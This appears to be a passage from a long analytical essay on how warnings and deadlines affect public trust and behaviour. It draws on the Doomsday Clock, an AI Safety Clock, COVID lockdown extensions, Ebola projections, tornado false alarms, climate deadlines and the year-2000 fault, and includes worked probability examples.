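In a 2025 article published by the Bulletin, Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig looked for a connection between the clock and health. According to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality*, American deaths from Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders were higher when the clock was closer to midnight, while deaths from cancer, HIV and diabetes were lower.

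Such correlations are easy to find between any two things that change steadily over time. From 1995 to 2024, the Clock's setting had a correlation of −0.94 with the calendar year, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline, so anything else that rose or fell steadily in those years would also correlate strongly with the Clock. For example, Alzheimer's deaths rose as the population aged, and HIV deaths fell as treatment improved. Single events can also create misleading correlations. The board moved the hands to 100 seconds to midnight in January 2020, just before death rates rose because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with the Clock.

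Comparing changes from one year to the next would remove much of the shared trend, but the hands have moved too rarely for this to be a strong test. Sinclair and Silbersweig call their work a first step and suggest the Clock may reflect social conditions that affect health, not that its announcements make people ill. Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* goes further, saying the study shows that "existential stress" may play a role. An explanation based on stress would also have to account for the fall in cancer deaths.

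### Nuclear fear and activism in the 1980s

Psychologists studied responses to the nuclear threat itself much more thoroughly. The main review, Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), drew on more than 50 studies going back to 1945, mostly surveys of Americans. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, which is roughly 1% a year over 40 years. Most expected to die if it happened. The proportion who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s.

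People nevertheless rarely thought about nuclear war and worried little about it. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but most did nothing to bring it about, not even sign a petition. Fiske found that people's beliefs had changed remarkably little over four decades, while the Clock ranged from two to twelve minutes to midnight. This counts against the Clock having a strong influence on the public, though the surveys asked different questions at different times and were not designed to test that influence.

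The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people had become numb to a danger too terrible to contemplate. Fiske offered a more ordinary explanation for their inaction: most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and there was no sign that they expected their actions to affect this one. Both could be true, but they have different implications for campaigners. A more frightening warning may further numb people who are already numb, while people who think they have no influence need a warning that shows them they do, as the fear-appeal model would also suggest.

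The evidence on activists fits the second explanation better. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of how people appraised and coped with the threat, found that more distressed people tended to have more faith in individual and collective action and less trust in political leaders. Appraisals, coping and emotions together predicted how politically active people were. Distress was also associated with efforts to escape or avoid the problem, so it did not simply lead to action, but the most distressed people had clearly not all given up hope.

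These are correlations, and campaigning may itself make people feel both more worried and more capable. Some people in the surveys Fiske reviewed thought nuclear war was possible and could not be prevented, yet reported little anxiety about it. A campaigner who measures only fear would miss these fatalists.

A protest movement can succeed even if most of the public doesn't take part. The Bulletin credits Western European protesters with inspiring the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, though surveys from the period show that few people were active. Such movements can also fade while the weapons remain. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces an earlier decline in American concern between 1963 and 1980, while the Clock moved from twelve to seven minutes to midnight.

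In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske warned fellow psychologists against assuming that nuclear war should be different from other political issues, or that everyone shared their concern. Researchers who campaign on a risk may see ordinary inattention to it as a disorder.

Most of this evidence is old. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable studies of people's responses since the Cold War. They saw renewed interest, but research had moved only partly beyond scattered one-off studies and was not yet a coherent field. The older findings may apply to AI in one respect, because decisions about both dangers rest with a few people whom most citizens cannot influence directly. But Americans in the 1980s had lived with nuclear weapons for decades, so opinions about AI may be easier to change.

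### Disputes over the Clock

Anders Sandberg, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, complained in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" could induce paralysis. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin replies that experts have to set aside nuance and judge whether things are getting better or worse, because a simple answer gives people something to talk about. But the hands would stay still if nuclear risk fell while AI risk rose by the same amount, although the two changes call for different responses. Midnight is also hard to define for climate change, as Bronson has acknowledged, because the damage builds up gradually.

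The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group often critical of other environmentalists, suggests that the setting may reflect nothing more objective than the board's mood. Benedict's comparison with a doctor partly answers this, since doctors also use judgement. But doctors can find out whether their patients recover, and they see enough patients to learn from their mistakes. The board has only one world to assess, and Psychiatric Times points out that if the worst happens, we probably won't live to know it.

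UnHerd argued in 2024 that the Clock does not account for how much less willing governments have become to use nuclear weapons. This is a fair objection to comparing 1953 with today, but the article's claim that their use is "practically inconceivable" is harder to justify. The board cites Russian hints about using them in Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

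The charge of political bias can mean that the board favours a party or that it favours particular policies. Benedict's defence was that the hands had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it, and as often under Republican presidents as Democratic ones. By 2015 the hands had moved away eight times and towards midnight 13 times, so "almost as often" was an overstatement, but six of the eight moves away came under Republicans. That is good evidence against simple party loyalty. The board may still favour particular policies. Keith Payne, a former US defence official, argued in *National Review* in 2010 that it gives too much weight to arms-control treaties. In its latest statement, the board also asks Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy", which many Republicans would not consider neutral advice.

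Repetition may be the most serious problem. The board has announced a new record four times since 2020, and Alex Barasch argued in *Slate* that keeping humanity on permanent high alert helps neither policy nor science. The Bulletin can answer that the hands have moved back before and could do so again. The Clock's history does not show whether people grow tired of the warnings, which is a separate question related to research on false alarms. The Clock's makers have also disagreed about how it should work. Rabinowitch spoke of "scaring men into rationality", while today's board members say they want to prompt action, not fear.

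### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024, the Swiss business school IMD started an AI Safety Clock modelled on the Bulletin's. Its midnight is the point at which AI with general human-level abilities escapes human control. A team led by Michael Wade follows more than a thousand websites and several thousand news feeds, and considers how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they work, how far they can act in the physical world and how they are regulated. The team then uses its own judgement, informed by these data, to set the time.

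Counting news reports may also make the danger appear to grow when companies announce more AI products or journalists write more about them, even if control over the systems has not changed. The team can correct for this, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

IMD first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight, then moved it to 26 in December 2024, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025. Like the Bulletin's minutes, these don't measure time, but they are easy to read as a countdown because AI forecasters do give dates for the arrival of human-level AI. The clock moved nine minutes in a year, and at that rate it would reach midnight around the end of 2027. To avoid that, IMD would have to move the hands more slowly, turn them back or start counting in seconds, as the Bulletin has.

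## Pandemic measures whose end dates moved

In the spring of 2020, many governments announced when COVID-19 restrictions would end, and several then moved the date. Because these dates marked the end of restrictions rather than the arrival of a danger, they are a limited guide to the effects of climate or AI warnings. But researchers surveyed people while the dates were moving, which provides some direct evidence of how people respond to a postponement.

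### Why an extension can feel worse than a long wait

People tend to judge an outcome against what they expected, which economists call a reference point, and to mind a disappointment more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise of the same size. Suppose each week of an eight-week lockdown takes one unit of effort, each week beyond the expected end takes an extra half unit, and a person gives up once the total passes nine. If the government announces all eight weeks at the start, the total is eight and the person stays home until the end. If it announces four weeks and later adds four more, the total would be ten, so the person gives up during the last week.

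Extending a lockdown can have effects other than disappointment. Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy*, point out that people try less hard when a goal moves further away, and that an extension may reduce trust in the authorities. But a long lockdown may convince people that the emergency is serious and make them more careful.

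### The dates announced and the dates kept

At a White House briefing on 16 March 2020, President Trump asked Americans to avoid restaurants, unnecessary travel and gatherings of more than ten people for the next 15 days. When a reporter asked how long the epidemic might last, he said people were talking about July or August. A week later he promised the country would reopen "very soon", according to The New York Times, and he began to speak of filling churches at Easter, 12 April. On 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April and called the Easter date "aspirational", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal social distancing guidelines to be extended to April 30, Trump says* (2020).

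Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House task force, never expected 15 days to be enough. In a memoir passage that Econlib quotes, she writes that she began working on an extension as soon as the administration agreed to the first 15 days.

Italy moved the end of its national lockdown twice.

| Measure | Announced | End date given | Length if kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines | 16 March | 30 March | 15 days | Extended |
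| US guidelines | 29 March | 30 April | 46 days | Expired on the date |
| Italian lockdown | 9 March | 3 April | 26 days | Extended |
| Italian lockdown | 1 April | 13 April | 36 days | Extended |
| Italian lockdown | 10 April | 3 May | 56 days | Gradual easing from 4 May |

The Italian government first closed schools nationwide until 15 March, then extended the closure to 3 April, and in May announced that they would stay closed until September.

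The American case is a poor test of how extensions affect compliance. CIDRAP's *Federal COVID-19 physical distancing measures expire, more states reopen* notes that the guidelines had no legal force. Many states also had their own orders, which would have continued whatever the president decided. Italy is a better test because the national government controlled both the rules and the end date.

### How Italians said they would respond

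The 2020 paper by Briscese and colleagues covered one survey. The full study, *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023), covers three. Each used a representative sample, with 894 people on 18–20 March, 891 on 8–10 April and 912 on 22–24 April. Each time, the researchers reminded people of the official end date and asked whether they expected the government to keep it. They then asked, in random order, what people would do if the government extended the lockdown by a few weeks, by a few months or indefinitely.

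Between 63% and 70% of people, depending on the length of the extension, said they would carry on as before. About 17% said they would isolate more, whatever the length. The share who said they would isolate less or stop following the rules rose from 12.4% for an extension of a few weeks to 19.5% for an indefinite one.

People were also more likely to isolate less if an extension was longer than they had expected. Briscese and colleagues compared these people with those who faced an extension of the length they had expected, adjusting for the extension's length and personal characteristics. The ratio of people who would isolate less to people who would isolate as much as before was about 1.5 times as high when the extension was longer than expected, and twice as high when it was much longer. For example, if 13% of a group would isolate less, 69% the same and 18% more when the extension matched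 their expectations, these estimates imply shares of about 25%, 64% and 11% when it was much longer than expected.

Extensions shorter than people expected made little difference to compliance. Announcing a long lockdown and ending it early may therefore avoid disappointing people, but it probably won't increase compliance.

The researchers could not randomly assign expectations, so people who expected the lockdown to end soon may also have been less patient or thought the virus less dangerous. Adjusting for fear of infection (which only the first survey measured), existing compliance and region hardly changed the results. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers also adjusted for what people expected. About 10% of respondents would have isolated less under all three extensions, and most of them had expected the government to keep to its end date. Disappointment could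 explain this, but so could a tendency among impatient people to expect early end dates.

In March, only 2.8% of Italians expected the lockdown to end on 3 April, as announced. By late April, almost 40% expected it to end on 3 May, the official date by then. Missing the announced date could therefore have disappointed many more people in May than in April.

Location data from about 170,000 mobile phones show that physical proximity between people fell steeply after the lockdown began, stayed low after the first extension and rose after the second. Briscese and colleagues think changing expectations help to explain the rise. But in their survey of 8–10 April, 71% already expected a few more weeks of lockdown and only a few people expected it to end on 13 April, so the second extension, to 3 May, was roughly what most had predicted. Warmer weather and falling case numbers, which the researchers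 also mention, seem more likely causes.

In the first survey, the reaction to bad surprises came almost entirely from people who followed all six recommended isolation practices. But with more data, people who followed only some of them reacted in much the same way.

The surveys also did not compare a long lockdown announced all at once with an equally long one announced in stages, which would test the eight-week example directly. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which a longer duration reduced acceptance of a lockdown far more than stricter rules did. Announcing the full length at the start might therefore lose some people's support immediately, whereas announcing it in stages would lose it later.

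### Whether compliance wore out

People became less careful in some places. An American study cited in *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance* found that compliance fell in every region of the country between early April and late November 2020, and that social distancing fell the most. Surveys in five cities in Australia, Britain and the United States also found a decline.

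Other studies found little change in compliance. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Their compliance was mostly stable, while their support for the measures tended to follow the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules. *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* found no decline between two Israeli surveys five months apart. However, the government had relaxed many rules by the second survey, so people could do less and still feel that they were complying.

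The Dutch study began after the American one ended, so these results are compatible if compliance fell from an unusual peak in spring 2020 and then levelled off. None of them shows that moving an end date caused the fall.

There is better evidence that weariness itself affects compliance. In Danish and German surveys of 34,582 people, *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* found that those who were more tired of the recommendations said they followed them less. In an experiment with another 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated also lowered their intention to comply.

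Britain delayed its lockdown partly because of a fear of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and start to break them when they were most needed. By 16 March 2020, before the lockdown began, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. According to Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, the government produced none. He reviewed the available evidence and concluded that it was not enough to constrain policy.

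In November 2025 the official inquiry into the pandemic described the response of Britain's governments as often "too little, too late" (UK Covid Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It attributed about 23,000 excess deaths to a week's delay in the first lockdown (NDTV, *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths*, 2025). Heneghan and Jefferson complain that the inquiry treats the advice about behavioural fatigue as having proved wrong but doesn't ask why officials accepted it (*Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, 2025).

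Later evidence that fatigue exists does little to support the case for waiting. If infections double every four days, they more than triple during a week's delay. To justify that delay, fatigue would have to set in quickly and be severe, but these studies found a gradual and partial decline in adherence, or none.

### Admitting uncertainty before the news changes

When a government announces a date it may have to revise, it could say that the date might change. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea with vaccines in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before most people knew how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing one.

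One randomly chosen group read that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that, a week later, the most reliable research found that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

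At first, admitting uncertainty did not detectably reduce trust or willingness to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read the confident announcement, leaving them 0.34 standard deviations less trusting than the other group. Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell further, although the gap between the groups (0.20 standard deviations) could be due to chance.

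Both announcements were wrong, because 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. The range may have helped because it was less wrong, or the representative may have kept more trust by admitting that the government did not know everything. Batteux and colleagues changed the number, the explanation and the promise about restrictions together, so they cannot tell which mattered. Participants also spent only a few minutes on the imaginary week, and they already had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic.

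Earlier studies cited in the trial's paper had mixed results. A vaguer announcement, in which officials were unsure how effective a vaccine would be, lowered both trust and willingness to get vaccinated. Financial forecasters who ignored uncertainty seemed less trustworthy once they turned out to be wrong, but a study of geological forecasts found no such difference. The trial is therefore encouraging evidence for giving a range with a reason. It provides little evidence about vague hedging, and none of its participants had to accept a later date.

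### A scenario reported as a prediction

A forecast can also fail because people respond to it. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a model of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. It projected that, without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour, there would be about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones. In another scenario, where about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated by late December, the epidemic was almost over by the same date.

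News outlets reported in headlines that Ebola could reach 1.4 million people within four months, but left out that this assumed no additional help. The scenario therefore read like a forecast. Liberia and Sierra Leone eventually reported fewer than 30,000 cases, even with neighbouring Guinea included.

*Ebola in West Africa*, the CDC's own account, says the worst-case scenarios helped bring about a massive international response and that the model was key to its speed and scale. The most useful result for governments was probably the estimate that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of cases at the peak, equivalent to doubling it every 19 days. This gave them a reason to act at once even if they didn't believe that 1.4 million people would fall ill.

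The response cannot explain the whole difference. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that from mid-October each patient in Liberia infected fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic was already shrinking. That was about three weeks after the CDC published its scenarios, too soon for much of the new foreign help to have taken effect. Changes in how local people cared for the sick and buried the dead may have slowed the spread more. In Sierra Leone, by the same estimates, each patient was still infecting about 1.9 others.

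The model may also have been too pessimistic from the start. As late as November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that different models gave different answers for Liberia. The final count alone cannot show whether the forecast was exaggerated or prevention worked, so it is easy to conclude afterwards that the danger was never real.

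Politicians can also benefit from stating a forecast's condition. When Trump extended the American guidelines, he said that 2.2 million people would have died "if we didn't do what we're doing". That figure came from models of an epidemic in which nobody took precautions, even those people would have taken without government advice, so it was a very generous baseline for judging his policies.

### When nobody controls the date

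A government can lift a lockdown on the announced date, even if that is unwise. It can also say in advance what would make it extend the lockdown, as Briscese and colleagues recommend. The British prime minister did something close to this on 23 March 2020, when he promised to review the lockdown after three weeks and relax it if the evidence allowed. A review date gives people something to look forward to without promising that restrictions will end then.

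AI forecasters can't control when AI arrives, and if it arrives later than they predicted, most people gain time to prepare and lose nothing. The disappointment that Briscese and colleagues studied should therefore be weaker, except among people who made sacrifices because of the date, such as leaving a career. Revising the forecast may still damage the forecaster's credibility, but for a different reason. Giving a range and stating the conditions should help whether or not the speaker controls the date.

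The closest AI equivalent of a lockdown would be a temporary pause in development. Governments or companies would choose its end date, and any extension would burden those who had stopped work. The Italian results suggest that if these people had agreed to six months and then learned that the pause would last a year, some would be less willing to comply, especially those who had believed the first date.

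## What happens to credibility when a deadline passes

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that a forecaster is well informed and a 30% chance that the forecaster is an alarmist. The probability that the event happens by the given date is what the forecaster said if the forecaster is well informed, but only 5% if the forecaster is an alarmist. If the date passes and nothing happens, how much less should the listener trust the forecaster?

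Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that a forecaster is informed and a 30% chance that the forecaster is an alarmist. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of an event by a deadline, and the deadline passes without it. This outcome had a 50% chance if the forecaster is informed and a 95% chance if the forecaster is an alarmist. The listener's probability that the forecaster is informed should therefore fall from 0.70 to (0.70 × 0.50) / (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.95), or about 0.55. If the listener had heard the same warning as "95% by then", an informed forecaster would have had only a 5% chance of this outcome, and the probability would fall to (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95), or about 0.11.

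| Chance of the event, as the listener heard it | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.98 |

(Trust starts at 0.70.)

A forecaster who sounds certain risks losing much more trust than they could gain. Raising a forecast from 50% to 95% increases the listener's trust by 0.02 if the event happens, but reduces it by 0.44 if it doesn't. When an informed forecaster correctly believes the odds are even, trust afterwards averages 0.76 if listeners hear "50%" and 0.54 if they hear "95%".

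Even modest claims reduce trust if they repeatedly fail. If a forecaster gave three separate events a 50% chance each and none happened, trust in the forecaster would fall to about 0.25.

People don't do this calculation, and they may forgive a failed prediction more or less than it would justify. Weather forecasting offers the most evidence, because meteorologists issue many warnings about events that don't happen.

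### False alarms about tornadoes and ice

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which nobody observes a tornado in the area and period the warning covers. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings.

The best-known evidence that false alarms do harm comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer notice saved lives to about the same degree. The weather service therefore could not expect to reduce casualties by warning more freely and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less freely to avoid them.

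*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives more direct evidence of what people did than casualty figures do. It reports telephone interviews with 804 people, held soon after 17 severe weather events, about whether they had taken any protective action. The actual false-alarm rate in their county predicted whether they had, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the rate, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

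In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm rate nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Respondents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were. But the average false-alarm rate in their counties was almost 90%, and about 30% of them lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false, so the study had few places with accurate warnings for comparison.

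Part of the disagreement may come from how people define a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. One respondent in the second group said of forecasters, "they lied to us". This group also tended to think false alarms were more frequent, though the link was weak. In the earlier example, the two groups could see the same quiet afternoon and disagree about whether the forecaster was informed.

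In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied false alarms directly. Students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and the researchers changed how readily a computer advised them to do so. Salting cost $1,000 of game money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The figures below combine students who saw only the advice with others who also saw the probability of freezing.

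| Computer advised salt if the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1 = same choices as people without advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose by a little under half a standard deviation as false alarms became rarer. Compliance rose at first but then fell sharply, probably because the adviser most reluctant to warn missed more than half of the freezing nights. People may therefore trust a forecaster who issues fewer warnings to avoid false alarms, but be less likely to follow the warnings.

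Telling students the probability of freezing made them trust the advice more, follow it more closely and make better decisions. LeClerc concludes that this works better than reducing false alarms. However, the direct comparison was with a cut in false alarms from 64% to only 60%, which few people would notice. The experiment gives good reason to publish probabilities, but it doesn't show that false alarms are harmless.

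Much of this may not carry over to long-range warnings. Tornado warnings last minutes and take little effort to obey, and forecasters get another chance to be right the same season. People who live with these warnings probably hear each one as a modest probability. If the listener in the example took a warning to mean a 25% chance, a false alarm would lower their trust only from 0.70 to 0.65. Someone who names a year for a catastrophe gives the public one chance in a decade to check the prediction, and may ask for much larger sacrifices.

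### Words, numbers and ranges

If the certainty people hear matters so much, the wording of a probability should matter too. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) tested this with events that were forecast as unlikely but then happened. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was unlikely to travel 3.5 km. Different groups saw this expressed as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone that far.

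The expert lost credibility however they had stated the probability. The loss was largest when they had said only "unlikely" and smallest when they had given only the number. Giving the word first and the number in brackets, a format that other researchers have recommended for scientific reports, did significantly worse than giving the number alone.

A second experiment, with 243 people and a forecast about a flood or a forest fire, added a range of "10–30%". The range protected the expert's credibility as well as "20%" did, and both protected it better than the word did. In a third experiment, with 246 people, a narrower range of "15–25%" also made no significant difference. An earlier study cited by Jenkins and colleagues, on forecasts of a terrorist attack, had found that people blamed an expert less when the expert had given a range. The vaccine trial by Batteux and colleagues also favoured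 a range, but that range described how well the vaccine worked and came with a reason for the uncertainty. A range of dates is more like a range for a vaccine's effectiveness than a range of likelihoods such as "10–30%".

The wording of the expert's forecast affected the participants' decisions less than it affected their ratings. It made no difference to whether they would evacuate the city after a second, identical warning, and little difference to what they would pay for insurance.

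These forecasters had not warned firmly enough, whereas someone whose deadline expires has warned of something that didn't happen. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), Jenkins and colleagues also tested a closer case, a "likely" event that fails to happen, and report that words and numbers did equally well. Jenkins (2018) suggests the reason is that "unlikely" directs people's attention to the event not happening, while "20%" leaves them thinking it might. "Likely" and "70%" both direct attention to the event happening, so neither prepares people better for its absence.

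Replacing "likely by 2030" with "70% by 2030" may not protect a forecaster much if 2030 passes without the predicted event. But the number lets anyone check later what the forecaster claimed, and it makes it harder for other people to restate the forecast as a certainty. Numbers have a clearer advantage over words when the chance of a disaster is small.

### Expired dates for climate catastrophe

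Forecasters don't fully control what the public hears, because some versions of a forecast spread more widely than others. In *Apocalypse now*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller online presence when they mentioned uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The media prefer non-scientists, perhaps because they sound more certain.

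According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, the collection held 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and 48 of them (61%) had expired by the end of 2020. On average, predictions made before 2000 placed the catastrophe 22 years ahead, and those made since placed it 21 years ahead.

The failed forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected would justify ignoring the next person who predicts the apocalypse in 20 years without giving reasons. They are weaker evidence about climate science, because the collection consists of extreme forecasts, many of them from people who were not scientists, and the most extreme predictions in any field will mostly fail. Rode and Fischbeck also note that people can observe an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, so nobody can learn from experience how often such forecasts come true. They argue that scientists who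 try to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. However, the study measured online presence and did not test whether anyone's trust fell.

Deciding which track record should count is difficult. *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* argues that the past performance of predictions on different problems can help to justify confidence in new ones. By that reasoning, a climate scientist's temperature forecasts from the 1980s are relevant to a forecast for 2050. A failed campaign slogan might also be slightly relevant if the same people produced the slogan and the forecast, but usually they didn't.

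The "100 months" campaign shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction tied to a deadline was wrong. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, launched it in August 2008, and one of its founders, Andrew Simms, wrote a monthly countdown in the *Guardian*. The campaign claimed that after 100 months, at the end of November 2016, warming would no longer be "likely" to stay below 2 °C, with "likely" meaning at least a two-in-three chance, as the IPCC defines it.

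Nothing visible happened when the 100 months ran out. In January 2017 Simms reported that he had asked a group of climate scientists and analysts whether they thought the world would probably stay below 2 °C of warming, and none did. On its own terms, the campaign's forecast held up fairly well. But anyone who had understood it as "100 months to save the world" saw the deadline pass and, less than two years later, heard that there were 12 years left.

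That second countdown must have been confusing for people who remembered the first. It concerned a stricter limit, 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C, but ended 14 years later. The dates differed because the first marked a drop in the odds of success and the second marked an emissions milestone. Newspaper readers could hardly be expected to know that, and might reasonably have concluded that campaigners simply move the date. It is unknown whether many did, because the campaign was too small to affect national opinion polls and there seems to be no survey of people who had followed it.

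### Passing 1.5 °C

The 1.5 °C limit on global warming is now becoming a much bigger test. The year 2024 was the first in which the global average temperature was more than 1.5 °C above the preindustrial level, and two studies in early 2025 concluded that this was probably a sign that the long-term average was crossing 1.5 °C too. That average, usually taken over 20 years, hasn't crossed it yet. In Palmer's *The hard road back from overshoot* (2026), the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj expects it to cross within about three years.

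There is no single date on which the world crosses 1.5 °C of warming. If average warming over the 20 years centred on 2030 reaches 1.5 °C, the measurements needed to confirm it will not be complete until about 2040, although scientists can estimate it sooner by other methods. The public will probably hear several times that the world has passed 1.5 °C, first for a hot month, then for a hot year, and then from a series of scientific estimates, so any official confirmation may no longer seem like news.

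The effect on credibility should depend on which claim people remember, so the same temperature record can raise one listener's trust and lower another's. Scientists who said that warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030 will have been right, and a listener using the arithmetic above should trust them more. People who said that catastrophe would begin at that point will look wrong, unless a disaster coincides with the crossing and seems to confirm their claim.

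Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has long opposed climate deadlines, expects the damage to come from people who took the 1.5 °C limit too seriously. He told Grist in 2025 that passing it would create a feeling that "it's game over" and lead to cynicism, disillusion and a loss of focus. He considers the limit arbitrary and thinks it was about 99% impossible to meet when governments adopted it in 2015, but he accepts that it may have helped to mobilize people at first.

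Kopp and colleagues also feared despair and a loss of trust, and the two would need different remedies. Hearing that every tenth of a degree still matters may help people who despair. But an explanation that the danger was always gradual could sound like an excuse to people who expected it to arrive suddenly.

Scientists and governments have started to use "overshoot" to mean exceeding 1.5 °C and later returning below it by removing carbon dioxide from the air. This keeps 1.5 °C as a goal, but makes it a level to return to instead of a limit. According to Palmer, IPCC chair Jim Skea warned a conference in 2025 that lay people may take the word to mean only exceeding the level, "without any notion of returning". Opponents of climate policy, who already collect examples of deadlines that have passed, could also present overshoot as another postponement.

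These effects are expected but have not yet been measured. *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists, says there is little evidence on how to strengthen that trust. The researchers intend to test 20 messages, including a news article about the accuracy of old climate models, and to question some participants again a week later. If that article increases trust, it would support the idea that people give scientists credit for accurate forecasts when someone points them out. None of the 20 messages addresses the passing of 1.5 °C, and the plan gives no results.

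### The year-2000 fault

A deadline can also pass without incident because people acted on the warning. The year-2000 computer fault is the classic example. In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits might calculate the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 0, and get minus 65. Similar errors threatened payrolls, pensions, interest payments, stock control and the many devices that contained a clock. Some engineers feared disruption to power grids and air traffic.

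Gartner, a research firm, estimated that the repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion, or roughly $365 per resident. Programmers searched old code line by line, replaced equipment and set the clocks on test systems forward to see what broke.

Some faults got through:

- In the last days of 1999, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few working days ahead.
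- The Pentagon lost information from some of its spy satellites for several hours.
- Radiation monitors failed at a Japanese nuclear plant, though without danger to the public.
- A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000. As a result, 154 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two had abortions as a direct result, and four others, whom the hospital had told they were at low risk, had babies with the condition.

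The year 2000 began without major power failures, and within days commentators were asking whether the Y2K bug had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money. The US Senate committee that had overseen the preparations disagreed and called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Twenty years later, *Time* was still explaining that the bug seemed like a joke because people working behind the scenes had taken it seriously.

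This is the prevention paradox. In the example from the start of this section, suppose an informed expert said that serious failures were 95% likely without repairs but only 5% likely with them. Once the repairs are done, a quiet new year is 95% likely whether the warning came from an informed expert or an alarmist. The listener therefore can't learn from a quiet new year which of them gave the warning, and trust should stay at 0.70. A listener who forgets about the repairs will lower it to 0.11, and one who thinks the repairs were equally likely to have worked or made no difference will lower it to 0.55.

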